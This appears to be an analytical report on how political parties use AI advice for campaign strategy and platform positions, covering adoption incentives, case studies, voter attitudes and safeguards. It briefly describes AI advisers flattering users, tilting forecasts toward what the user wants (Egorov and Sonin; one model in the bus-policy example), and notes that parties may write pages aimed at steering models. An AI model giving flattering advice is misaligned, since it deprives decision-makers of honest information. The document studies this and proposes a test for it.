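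Sometimes the copying between campaigns is obvious. In 2010 the consultant Tommy Hopper admitted to reusing a message from a Kansas congressional race for two other candidates, one running for Congress in Tennessee and the other for agriculture commissioner in Alabama.

The study does not show that the shared strategies won votes. A firm can spread a bad strategy as easily as a good one if its clients keep winning for other reasons. This makes consultants a likely route for AI advice to reach campaigns. Once a firm uses a model to choose which issues its clients should stress, dozens of candidates may follow the model's advice without deciding to use AI themselves.

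Consultants spread strategies within a party much more than between parties. In the three elections they studied, Nyhan and Montgomery found only one case of a firm working for both Democrats and Republicans in the same year. AI could weaken this barrier, because the companies behind the leading LLMs sell to almost anyone. If consultants for each party ask the same model for advice, both parties might get similar suggestions.

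### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were an early chance to see whether parties copy each other's use of AI. Deck (2026) reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the previous election cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the ads. Before the vote, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that strategists and experts thought such ads appeared effective. It cited a study of whether people can recognise deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and whether deepfakes affect their opinions, which does not show that they change votes.

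Democrats mostly did not follow. Axios reported in April that many Democratic operatives were wary of the privacy risks and worried about their own jobs. By October, Democrats were using the GOP's AI advertisements against it, presenting them as typical of a party that doesn't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

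The Republicans then lost badly. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists took the defeat as a reason to keep experimenting, saying campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Losing parties therefore don't always copy the winners, which in this case would have meant giving up AI advertising.

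That is hard to refute, though it may sound like an excuse. The party did badly everywhere, for many reasons, and one election is far too little data to detect a half-point effect in either direction. Election results alone also can't justify the verdict that the advertisements swayed nobody. When the evidence is this weak, people who believe in a method can keep using it after a defeat, and their rivals can keep refusing it after a victory.

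### When both parties adopt

A party deciding whether to use AI has to consider what its rival will do. Suppose a party that uses AI gains 0.5 points of vote share from a rival that doesn't. Using AI also takes money and staff time and gives the party less control over its message, and the party minds these drawbacks as much as losing 0.1 points. If both parties use equally good AI, their gains cancel out and each is left with the drawbacks.

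| | Rival uses AI | Rival doesn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Party uses AI** | Party −0.1, rival −0.1 | Party +0.4, rival −0.5 |
| **Party doesn't use AI** | Party −0.5, rival +0.4 | Party 0, rival 0 |

If the rival uses AI, the party gets −0.1 by using it too and −0.5 by not using it. If the rival doesn't use AI, the party gets +0.4 by using it and 0 by not using it. The party is therefore better off using AI whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither used AI. When both sides have equally good AI, the dilemma arises whenever the cost is above zero but smaller than the gain.

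Several changes to the numbers would end the dilemma. If the cost exceeds the gain, neither party adopts. If AI saves money overall, both are better off adopting, even though neither gains a vote advantage. If one party has better data, AI might be worth 0.5 points to it and only 0.2 to its rival. When both use AI, the party with better data then nets 0.2 points after costs. The rival ends up at −0.4, but it would be at −0.5 if it refused.

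Voters can also punish the party that uses AI, which is what the Democrats were counting on. If a backlash takes 0.6 points from the only party using AI, that party ends up at −0.2 and the party that refuses gains 0.1. Each party then does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The Democrats won, but their victory doesn't show that there was a backlash, let alone how large it was. Voters also can't punish AI use they don't know about. They can recognize an obviously artificial video, but they won't know that a model is advising a leader on tax policy unless someone leaks it.

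The party has to guess the true gain when it decides whether to use AI. With these numbers, if AI would add either 0.5 points or nothing, using it is worthwhile when the party thinks the chance of the 0.5-point gain is above 20%. A rumour that a rival has something new could be enough to convince it of that. Campaign managers may need even less persuading, because a manager who turns down a tool and then loses to a rival who used it will have to explain that choice.

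Once both parties use AI, election results no longer show whether it works. If it is worth 0.5 points to each party, the gains cancel out, and the vote is the same as if AI had no effect. No party is left without AI for comparison, so a useless method could stay in use for a long time unless a party tests it in an experiment or one side stops using it.

### Whether the pressure extends to positions

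The Republican project that responded to the 2012 election recommended changing positions as well as methods, so the two can be compared. It described itself as "not a policy committee" but made an exception for immigration. Romney had won only 27% of the Hispanic vote, compared with 44% for George W. Bush in an earlier election, and the project warned that without comprehensive immigration reform the party's appeal would shrink to its core supporters.

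A year later the party was celebrating its better data and new field staff, while immigration reform had stalled in the Republican-controlled House. WNYC reported that party leaders avoided the subject on their anniversary press call. Glenn McCall, one of the project's authors, said they were not dictating how Congress handled the issue.

Competition pushed the party towards both changes, and the same people recommended them after the same defeat, so the difference probably depended on who could carry them out and who objected. The national committee could hire analysts itself, and hardly anyone in the party minded. Changing the position on immigration required the votes of House members and met organised opposition within the party, where many conservatives were furious at what they saw as the party establishment trying to control the agenda.

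The advice on immigration may also have been wrong. Trump won the presidency in 2016 while promising a border wall and mass deportations. His victory shows how uncertain the warning was, though it doesn't prove that reform would have cost votes. Politicians who already dislike a recommendation can easily use such uncertainty to reject it.

This was one issue in one party, and no AI model was involved. A confident forecast from a model might have been harder to dismiss, but House members would still have feared their own primary voters.

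Parties can change which issues they emphasize more easily than they can change their positions. Nyhan and Montgomery's results for emphasis were stronger than those for risk-taking and applied to both incumbents and challengers. So if pressure to use AI spreads from delivery into platform strategy, it will probably start with the choice of issues, where consultants already have influence.

A party that has bought a system of synthetic voters to test its advertisements can then use it to test a policy, such as a tax cut, at almost no extra cost. How it uses the results depends on who controls the platform. The Republican committee of 2013 could not impose immigration reform on Congress, but in 2024 Trump's campaign could have a small team rewrite the party's platform on abortion.

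## How much platform judgment has moved to AI and what holds it back

By late 2026, many campaigns used AI daily for research and writing, and some used it to look for issues to emphasize. No established party is known to have let a model decide its positions, and the parties that have come closest are all small or new.

### What campaign professionals use AI for

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) represents people who sell strategy, advertising and data work to campaigns. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March 2026 online survey of 213 members. In it, 57% said they used AI daily, up from 34% a year earlier, and 85% expected to use it more in the midterms than they had in 2024. Asked where AI had been most valuable, 38% chose drafting proposals and other internal documents, 37% summarising research, news or transcripts, and 34%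 brainstorming about message or strategy.

Brainstorming is the only one of these three tasks that clearly involves platform strategy, and it could include anything from slogans to tax policy. About a quarter of members ranked AI replacing human judgment among their top three concerns. That share was the same in 2025, so the rise in daily use doesn't seem to have made consultants more worried about it. Far more worried about deepfakes and misinformation.

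Four newsletter authors and consultants ran a second survey, of 68 campaign professionals, in May 2026. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 74% of respondents think AI will be essential to compete within the next election cycle or two. The table combines Greenwood's figures with those from Anchor Change, the newsletter of Katie Harbath, who helped run the survey.

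| Task | Share using AI for it | Closest level of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing production | 77% | Mostly wording |
| Research | 65% | None directly |
| News monitoring | 64% | None directly |
| Drafting copy | 59% | Wording |
| Creating advertisements | 53% | Wording |
| Voter targeting | 22% | Whom to contact |
| Chatbots or automated replies to voters | 18% | Wording |

With only 68 respondents, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 10 points even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do. The figure is also a prediction, so it isn't evidence that AI wins votes, though a belief this common can be enough to make a method spread.

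Using AI for research may affect platforms more than the table suggests. When a staff member asks a model to condense 300 pages of polls and news, the model selects what seems important, and the person writing the platform may never see the rest. Neither survey measured how often this changed a candidate's or party's positions.

Some parties outside the United States describe similar uses. Chong Sin Woon, secretary-general of the Malaysian Chinese Association, says in The Star's *From ceramah to chatbots* that "Political parties can no longer operate without AI". His party uploads electoral rolls, membership records and internal surveys to an AI platform, which combines and analyses them. It also uses AI to track contentious issues and shape its messages. This could influence which issues the party stresses, but Chong describes the output as information for campaign teams. Officials from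 other Malaysian parties made more modest claims, saying that AI would complement traditional campaigning.

### Team Mirai

Japan's Team Mirai has done the most to bring AI into platform writing. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer, founded the party in May 2025. In the lower house election of February 2026, it won 3.97 million votes, or 6.9%, according to Asia Times. That gave it 11 of the 465 seats, more than twice its target of five.

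Japan's Team Mirai runs a chatbot that explains the party's proposals, answers questions and collects suggestions. Voters can also talk to an AI interviewer, which takes them through a subject, asks about their experience and challenges their views. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, report that the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions for its manifesto, and that people have spent about 8,000 hours with the interviewer since 2025.

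It is hard to tell how often the suggestions changed a policy, because Sanders and Schneier are sympathetic to the party and rely largely on Anno's own account. The biggest issue of the election was the cost of living, and the major parties promised to reduce the sales tax. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the subject and kept its position that the tax should stay as it was. It offered families a child tax credit and proposed lower social insurance contributions. Nothing in Anno's account suggests that a model chose the tax position.

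Team Mirai has automated much of the work of gathering opinions. Its AI tools make it easier for thousands of people to comment on a manifesto, but the party's leaders still decide what to do about the comments and are free to ignore them. The tools' output therefore counts as advice, by the test of whether people weigh it and can give their own reasons.

Team Mirai's tax position might still have been the best way to win votes. Analysts quoted in The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) consider the party's contrarian stance a critical reason for its success. When every large party promises roughly the same tax cut, a small party can do well by appealing to the minority who oppose it. A model told to maximise the party's votes could therefore have recommended the position its leaders already held. We can't tell from one case of agreement whether a model or a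 leader is in charge.

Using AI to gather opinions can also give it influence over what a party decides. One person who spent two minutes on each of 6,000 suggestions would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, so a small party can read them all. Reviewing 8,000 hours of interviews would be much harder. If staff rely on a model to summarise the interviews, the model influences which complaints reach the leadership, and nobody can overrule it on a complaint they never saw. The people who talk to the bot are also unlikely to be typical voters, even if the model summarises their views accurately.

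Anno told Sanders and Schneier that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had agreed to start using two of Team Mirai's tools. One explains parliamentary bills to the public, and the other makes political finances easier to follow. The agreement shows that a dominant party will borrow technology from a newcomer with 11 seats, but neither tool helps a party choose its platform.

### Path to Rebirth and the Synthetic Party

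Another new Japanese party promised to hand over much more. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, launched Path to Rebirth in January 2025. He stepped down after all 42 of its Tokyo assembly candidates and all 10 of its upper house candidates lost. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, succeeded him. In September 2025 Okumura announced that an AI, represented by a cartoon penguin, would lead the party and that he would be its assistant. "The party will entrust decision-making to AI," he said, as quoted in Lau and Asada's *AI have a dream?*. A human had to remain the party's legal representative.

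The AI's job was narrower than its title suggested. According to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, it would make decisions such as how to distribute resources among members, but would not dictate their political activities. It also had little platform to take over, because members could set their own agendas. The party, called 再生の道 in Japanese, did make investment in education its priority in its official 2025 election notice, so AFP slightly overstates when it reports that the party had no policy platform.

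Okumura gave no date for the AI to start work, and more than a year later there appears to be no public report that it has made any decisions. The plan fits the idea that defeat makes parties more willing to try new methods. But a party with no seats had little to lose, and the penguin brought it attention around the world.

The artists behind Denmark's Synthetic Party, who call themselves Computer Lars, generated its programme with a language model trained on texts from Danish fringe parties going back to 1970. A chatbot named Leader Lars spoke for it online. One of the party's policies was a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average wage. The party wanted to represent Danes who don't vote, but it didn't collect enough signatures to stand in the 2022 general election.

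The artists' project counts as delegation, but competition for votes did not cause it. The model recombined the ideas of parties that had mostly failed to win seats, and nobody asked it to find a popular platform. The artists were interested in what such a party would say, so the project is weak evidence about what parties that need votes will do.

In 2024, two candidates also promised to defer to chatbots, one running for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the other for the British parliament in Brighton. Neither won. Lau and Asada report that OpenAI cut off both men's access to its software.

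### Whether politicians follow opinion research

Parties could get advice about what voters want long before LLMs. If they used polls mainly to sell policies they had already chosen, they might use AI the same way.

Jacobs and Shapiro (2000) argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* that American politicians in the 1990s used polls to learn how to win support for policies they had already largely chosen. Their main case is Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994. Clinton and his advisers largely settled the policy on grounds other than polls, including their own beliefs. The White House polled heavily to find words and arguments that would make it popular. Jacobs and Shapiro found much the same among the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995.

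Evidence from Germany suggests that opinion research can also change the positions politicians take. In *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?*, Hager and Hilbig (2020) studied polling reports that the German government had commissioned and later had to declassify. They compared cabinet members' speeches from the days just before and just after a report reached them. After receiving a report, ministers spoke more about its subjects, and the positions they took moved towards majority opinion. Because the comparison covers only a few days, slower political changes can't easily explain the result.

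The two findings conflict less than they seem. Hager and Hilbig measured speeches, and a minister can say something popular without changing the law. But a platform also consists of public statements, so their evidence is more relevant to platform strategy than a study of legislation would be. Clinton had staked his presidency on health care, whereas German ministers gave speeches on many subjects they cared about less. Politicians probably follow polls most readily on issues where they have no strong view.

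If AI advice works the same way, parties will first use it to settle the minor positions that no one in the party feels strongly about. A platform contains dozens of these, and together they can matter a great deal. The timing also favours vote-seeking advice, because parties finish their platforms as an election approaches, when Jacobs and Shapiro expect politicians to follow public opinion more closely.

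A poll might show that 60% of voters dislike a policy, but someone still has to decide whether to drop, change or defend it. An LLM can turn the same figures into a recommendation, a new draft and a list of reasons within a minute, so people no longer have to think through the choice themselves.

### What voters object to

Voters are wary of AI in politics and much more hostile to letting it make decisions. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

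| | Britain (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI that replaces politicians' judgment. British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps politicians. They were less favourable to AI that replaces politicians' judgment once Pickering and colleagues controlled for attitudes to AI. People on the British right were more supportive of both uses, while ideology made no clear difference in Japan.

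The word "robots" may have put some people off, and opinions could have changed since 2024. The questions also don't cover the most likely form of delegation, in which a model chooses a platform and a leader approves it. Voters might see that as help or as replacement, depending on who describes it.

American voters judge AI largely by whether they think it will deceive them. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reported in October on a poll of 1,568 likely voters commissioned by the AAPC's foundation. In the poll, 95% said it was unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% said so even if the video carried a notice that it was AI. Using AI for fundraising emails and texts was unacceptable to 51% without a notice and 46% with one. Julie Sweet of the AAPC said that voters were more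 comfortable with AI doing "back-office" work such as analysing data.

Advice on positions is also back-office work, but it affects voters far more than a fundraising email does. The questions Greenwood reports were about messages, so the answers don't show that respondents would accept a model choosing a party's tax policy. Pickering and colleagues' results suggest that most people wouldn't, at least in Britain.

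A party doesn't necessarily lose votes when people disapprove of how it uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. People disliked most campaign uses of AI and objected most strongly to deception, but parties that used AI deceptively did not become much less popular. Someone who dislikes how a party chose its policies may still prefer those policies to the other party's.

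### Members, donors and coalition partners

People inside a party can block a position no matter who or what proposed it, as House Republicans did with immigration reform after 2012. Where members have more power, a model's recommendation would have to overcome the same resistance.

This restraint is weakest in parties with few members. Team Mirai had about 2,600 registered members at the February election, or roughly one for every 1,500 people who voted for it. A party like that can rewrite its manifesto without upsetting branches or affiliated unions, and its members may have joined because they like technology. If delegation spreads, new parties are a likely place for it to start.

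State funding of parties reduces the influence of rich donors with strong opinions, but it also means that votes bring in money, which makes advice on winning votes more valuable. Team Mirai received roughly $1 million in public money after winning its first seat in 2025, and about $5 million after the 2026 election.

Where parties govern in coalitions, the platform that wins the most votes may not give a party its best chance of governing. Suppose a party's current platform would win it 50 seats and a 60% chance of entering government. An AI model recommends another that would win 53 seats but includes a promise no likely partner would accept, which cuts the chance of governing to 40%. A party that mainly wants to govern should reject that advice. Partners also need to know what a party will insist on, and they may not trust one whose positions change with each new forecast.

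Coalition bargaining only holds back a model told to maximise votes. If the party asks instead for the platform most likely to get it into government, the model can also consider potential partners, though it will have few past coalition talks to learn from. In the United States and in countries where one party usually governs alone, coalition bargaining offers little restraint.

### Leaders who must explain their positions

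A party leader has to defend the platform in interviews and debates, where follow-up questions are hard to predict. A leader who only approved a model's choice has to learn the reasons for it afterwards. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, told Lau and Asada that people expect human politicians to act on their own initiative, and that voters should remember who is accountable.

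Politicians sometimes hold each other to this expectation. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat criticised colleagues for drafting parliamentary speeches with ChatGPT and warned them against outsourcing their judgment to machines. He was objecting to the use of AI for wording, the second of the five levels, and would presumably object even more to using it to choose policy.

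But a leader could rehearse with an LLM that plays a hostile interviewer and have a fluent answer to almost every question. Politicians already defend policies that advisers wrote, often convincingly. The need to explain a position therefore rules out recommendations that sound absurd, but it doesn't ensure that the leader has thought through the others.

Outsiders also find it hard to prove that a position came from a model. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* discusses the Trump administration's 2025 tariffs. Observers worked out the formula behind the numbers and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that the connection cannot be proved. The formula was simple enough for officials to have thought of it themselves, and the chatbots had warned that it was too simple. With an ordinary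 policy, such as a larger child tax credit, outsiders would not have even this clue.

### If parties hide their use or the advice improves

Parties have good reason not to disclose their use of AI. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% of 1,000 respondents wanted campaigns to always disclose when they use AI to write, edit or generate messages. Yet an AAPC Foundation study discussed in Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* found that such disclosures make an advertisement less credible. Among the professionals in the May survey who used AI for material that voters see, only 12% always disclosed it. A campaign could label every advertisement and still never mention that a model had recommended its policies, because recommending a policy doesn't involve writing a message.

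Secrecy and better advice would weaken different restraints.

| Restraint | If the party hides its use of AI | If the advice improves |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' dislike of AI in politics | Much weaker, unless someone leaks it | Somewhat weaker |
| Members and donors with convictions | About as strong | Weaker among those who mainly want to win |
| Coalition partners | About as strong | Weaker, if the model takes partners into account |
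| Leaders' need to explain themselves | About as strong | Weaker, because the reasons improve too |

A party can hide from voters how it chose a position, but its members, donors and partners can still see the position and will resist it if they dislike it. Leaders may even do better with these groups by being open about the method, since they can't use a forecast to persuade people who don't know it exists.

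The two changes also reinforce each other. Suppose a model's advice would gain a party 0.1 points of vote share beyond what its own pollsters would achieve, and a leak would lose it 0.5 points. Using the model in secret makes sense only if the chance of a leak is below 20%. If better advice would gain the party 0.4 points, secret use would make sense at any chance below 80%. The 0.5-point loss is a guess, since nobody has measured how voters react on learning that a model chose a party's platform. Jungherr and colleagues' results suggest the loss could be smaller, in which case fear of exposure would deter parties even less.

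Convictions are probably the most durable restraint on delegating platform decisions to AI. A party member who thinks abortion is wrong, or that a wealth tax is just, won't change their mind because forecasts have become more accurate. But many people in politics hold firm views on only a few issues, and on the rest they want positions that help them win. Since they can't tell from election results whether a model's advice has improved, they are likely to rely on its reputation, as candidates already do with consultants.

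## What parties risk by relying on models and how they can keep control

### The case for relying on a model

A party that refuses AI advice must rely on politicians and campaign professionals, who often misjudge voters and tend to hear most from activists and donors. The best argument for relying on a model is that it could help the party notice voters whom these insiders neglect.

An LLM can read every answer to an open survey question, including answers from people no canvasser would visit. It also seems to respond strongly to what people say they want. Just before Japan's February 2026 election, the political scientist Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked several models which party 36,300 imaginary voters should support. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that changing a voter's view on one policy shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing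 the voter's gender or region shifted them by only 0.5 to 7.

Models given only a demographic profile tend to produce stereotypes. A party that wants to understand night-shift cleaners should therefore give the model statements from real cleaners instead of asking it to imagine their views.

### When rivals get the same advice

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The analogy is to farmers who all plant the same crop variety and can all lose their harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions.

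In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither adopted it. The proof needs two conditions:

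- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either is still better, on average, than its second choice.
- The firm that chooses second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The same thing can happen to parties. Suppose two parties are each looking for a neglected issue to make their own. Three are available, worth 10,000 votes, 2,000 votes and nothing. Each party's strategists rank them correctly 60% of the time and in reverse order the other 40%. A model ranks them correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order the other 30%. Either party may choose first, and the other can't take the same issue. The table shows a party's average gain in votes.

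| | Rival uses its strategists | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Party uses its strategists** | 4,720 | 4,440 |
| **Party uses the model** | 5,440 | 4,500 |

Each party gains more votes by using the model, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and gain 4,500 votes each, instead of the 4,720 each would gain if neither used it. When both follow the model's ranking, the party that chooses second always gets the issue worth 2,000, and if the ranking is wrong, neither takes the best issue. When the parties rely on strategists who make separate mistakes, one party's mistake sometimes leaves the best issue for the other. Unlike in the earlier example of parties adopting AI, both end up worse off here even if the model is free.

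The loss in this example is less than 5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in the hiring markets it studies. Unlike employers choosing among applicants, two parties can choose the same issue, and similar advice may be correct if both need the median voter. The greater danger is to voters whose concerns the shared model misses, because every party might fail to raise them.

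Parties that choose different models may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

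Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, however, so people would probably also agree more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined research on models' answers to open-ended requests. It found that the evidence of sameness was weaker than originally claimed and that prompting could make answers more varied.

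Advice on business strategy is closer to what a party would ask for. Levina (2026) reports that in thousands of simulations, leading models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies whatever the context. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced this bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. If models treat politics the same way, they could advise both a farmers' party and a big-city party to campaign on the same fashionable theme.

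Competition may partly correct this. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) had models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. The model that did best varied with the amount of competition, and switching models changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. Small parties under proportional representation can similarly win votes by offering something the others don't, as Team Mirai did on the sales tax. Two large parties competing for the same swing voters have less to gain from being different.

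### Biased and flattering advice

In Hall and Miyazaki's test, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though several other parties had similar positions on the issues tested. The party holds about 0.9% of lower house seats. Hall and Miyazaki suspect the models favored it because its newspaper is free online, while major national newspapers block AI companies' software from collecting their articles. When asked to classify websites, the models often labelled the party's site as independent journalism.

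That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't prove it. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to a16z crypto, an arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and says his writing is independent of that work.

The models in this test advised voters, but a party's strategists would face the same problem. A model may overestimate support for opinions that are free to read. Rivals can exploit this, and Free Systems expects parties to start writing policy pages for AI systems to read. A strategist who asks a model about a rival's housing plan could then get the rival's sales pitch, presented as analysis.

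A model may also tell its users what they want to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses an AI adviser that has an incentive to please the user as well as to be accurate, and so tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who know this can discount the tilt, but they still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts. Suppose a leader likes a policy, and the model therefore calls it popular whenever support is above 35%. Even a leader who knows that the model exaggerates can't tell whether "popular" means 40% or 70%.

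Egorov and Sonin's paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much real models flatter politicians. But it suggests testing a model by varying what the user claims to want separately from what the user claims to believe. A party can give the model the same evidence four times, each time with a different combination of stated preference (it likes or dislikes a policy) and stated expectation (the policy will be popular or unpopular). If the forecast changes with the stated preference, it is at least partly flattery.

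### Suppliers with political interests

AI companies and investors spend heavily on elections to get the laws they want. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 midterms at $72.3 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker's figure of $79 million.

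Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

Both AI companies distance themselves from campaigning. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that Brockman's support is personal. Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* calls this "technically true, though not meaningfully so", because OpenAI's chief global affairs officer encouraged the founding of Leading the Future.

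Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit, on condition that the money isn't used to influence any candidate's election. But Axios (2026) reports that the nonprofit is tied to three super PACs that do back candidates, and a restricted donation can free other money for campaigning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First network. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker of election filings, lists $65 million in two Meta committees that had not yet been active.

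It is hard to see what this spending achieved. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost to a Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. White (2026) also counted the cryptocurrency industry's spending in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* and found that the side these industries backed had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so the results don't show that the money was useless.

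There is no evidence that any of these companies has tilted its model's political advice. The spending only shows that they have a motive, mainly on AI policy. That issue now matters to many voters. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Unlike super PAC spending, which must be reported, a small change in a model's advice would be invisible to anyone outside the company.

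A party should therefore be especially careful about asking a company's model what to promise on AI regulation. Comparing models from companies on opposite sides of the dispute would help. Running a freely available model on the party's own computers would also help, because the supplier couldn't see the party's plans, or withdraw or alter the model during the campaign. Any bias from the model's training would remain.

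### Losing the ability to judge the advice

Political staff learn to judge voters partly by doing the work that AI is taking over, such as reading survey answers and drafting policies. A party that gives this work to a model may still employ experienced strategists who can spot a bad recommendation, but it stops training their successors. The researchers who studied business strategy compared an LLM to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" (Fortune, 2026). Junior advisers are useful as long as somebody more senior can correct them, and senior strategists usually start out doing the kind of work the party has given to the model.

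No published study appears to have measured this loss among party staff. The Wharton experiments with chatbot answers showed people failing to use their judgment in a single session, not losing it over several years. Election results come too rarely to reveal a gradual decline. A party could check by having its staff predict a few dozen poll results each year without AI and seeing whether their accuracy falls. Comparing their predictions with the model's would also show whether the model is more accurate than the staff.

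### Rules that parties have adopted

The rules that parties have announced mostly concern which tools staff may use and what the public sees. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Google's Gemini for tasks such as coding and data analysis. An official told Axios that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools and that staff use of AI has risen under the policy. The rule may help protect data, but Axios mentions no limits on which decisions Gemini can influence. The rule also prevents staff from comparing Gemini's advice with ChatGPT's or Claude's.

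New Zealand's parties described their plans for the 2026 election in 1News' *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026).

| Party | Public material | Research and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| National | Some AI content on social media, which it tries to label | Not mentioned |
| Labour | No AI images or videos | Not mentioned |
| ACT | AI helps with drafting and content, and staff check it before release | AI helps with policy research |
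| Greens | No plans to use generative AI | Staff encouraged to avoid AI tools where possible |
| New Zealand First | Labelled AI images allowed, but no AI-drafted scripts, slogans or messaging | No AI-drafted strategies |
| Te Pāti Māori | AI use must be disclosed and respect Māori custom | Not mentioned |

New Zealand First was the only party to explicitly rule out using AI in strategy, but its promise covers only drafting. A strategist could ask a model for ideas, write the document alone, and still claim to have kept the promise. ACT promised that staff would check AI-assisted material before releasing it to the public, which leaves out research that only the leadership sees. The Greens admitted that they could not guarantee an AI-free campaign.

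### Following one policy through a better procedure

A party that wants to use AI without delegating its platform needs rules about decisions as well as tools. Suppose its rulebook reserves every position in the platform for a policy committee of 15 people, elected by the members. The committee is considering whether to promise free bus travel for people under 25. It could proceed as follows:

1. Record a view first. Before seeing any AI output, each committee member votes and writes down a reason. They favour free travel by 9 votes to 6, mainly because it would help young people get to work and college.
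2. Ask several models. Staff give models from three companies the same evidence, including 4,000 answers to an open survey question about transport. They ask each model to assess free travel and, separately, to assess spending the same money on later buses. They repeat the questions while varying what the party claims to want and believe. One model always recommends whatever the party says it wants, so they discard its advice. The other two recommend free travel, but both also mention complaints from small towns that the last bus leaves before evening shifts end.
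3. Check with real people. Staff read 200 of the 4,000 answers, chosen at random, and find the complaint in 18 of them. The party then polls 2,000 people, asking half about each policy. Free travel gets 56% support and later buses 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. In small towns, where 250 people answered each question, later buses lead by 62% to 45%, which is too large a gap to put down to chance.
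4. Decide and defend. The committee chooses later buses by 10 votes to 5, arguing that a free ticket is no use where there is no bus. Members have to defend the choice to a colleague playing a hostile interviewer, without notes from a model.
5. Keep a log. Staff record which models they used, the prompts, the recommendations, both votes and the reasons.

In this example, AI helped the committee notice voters it had overlooked, and the committee still overruled the models' recommendation. Using several models was a weaker check than the poll because good models often make the same mistakes.

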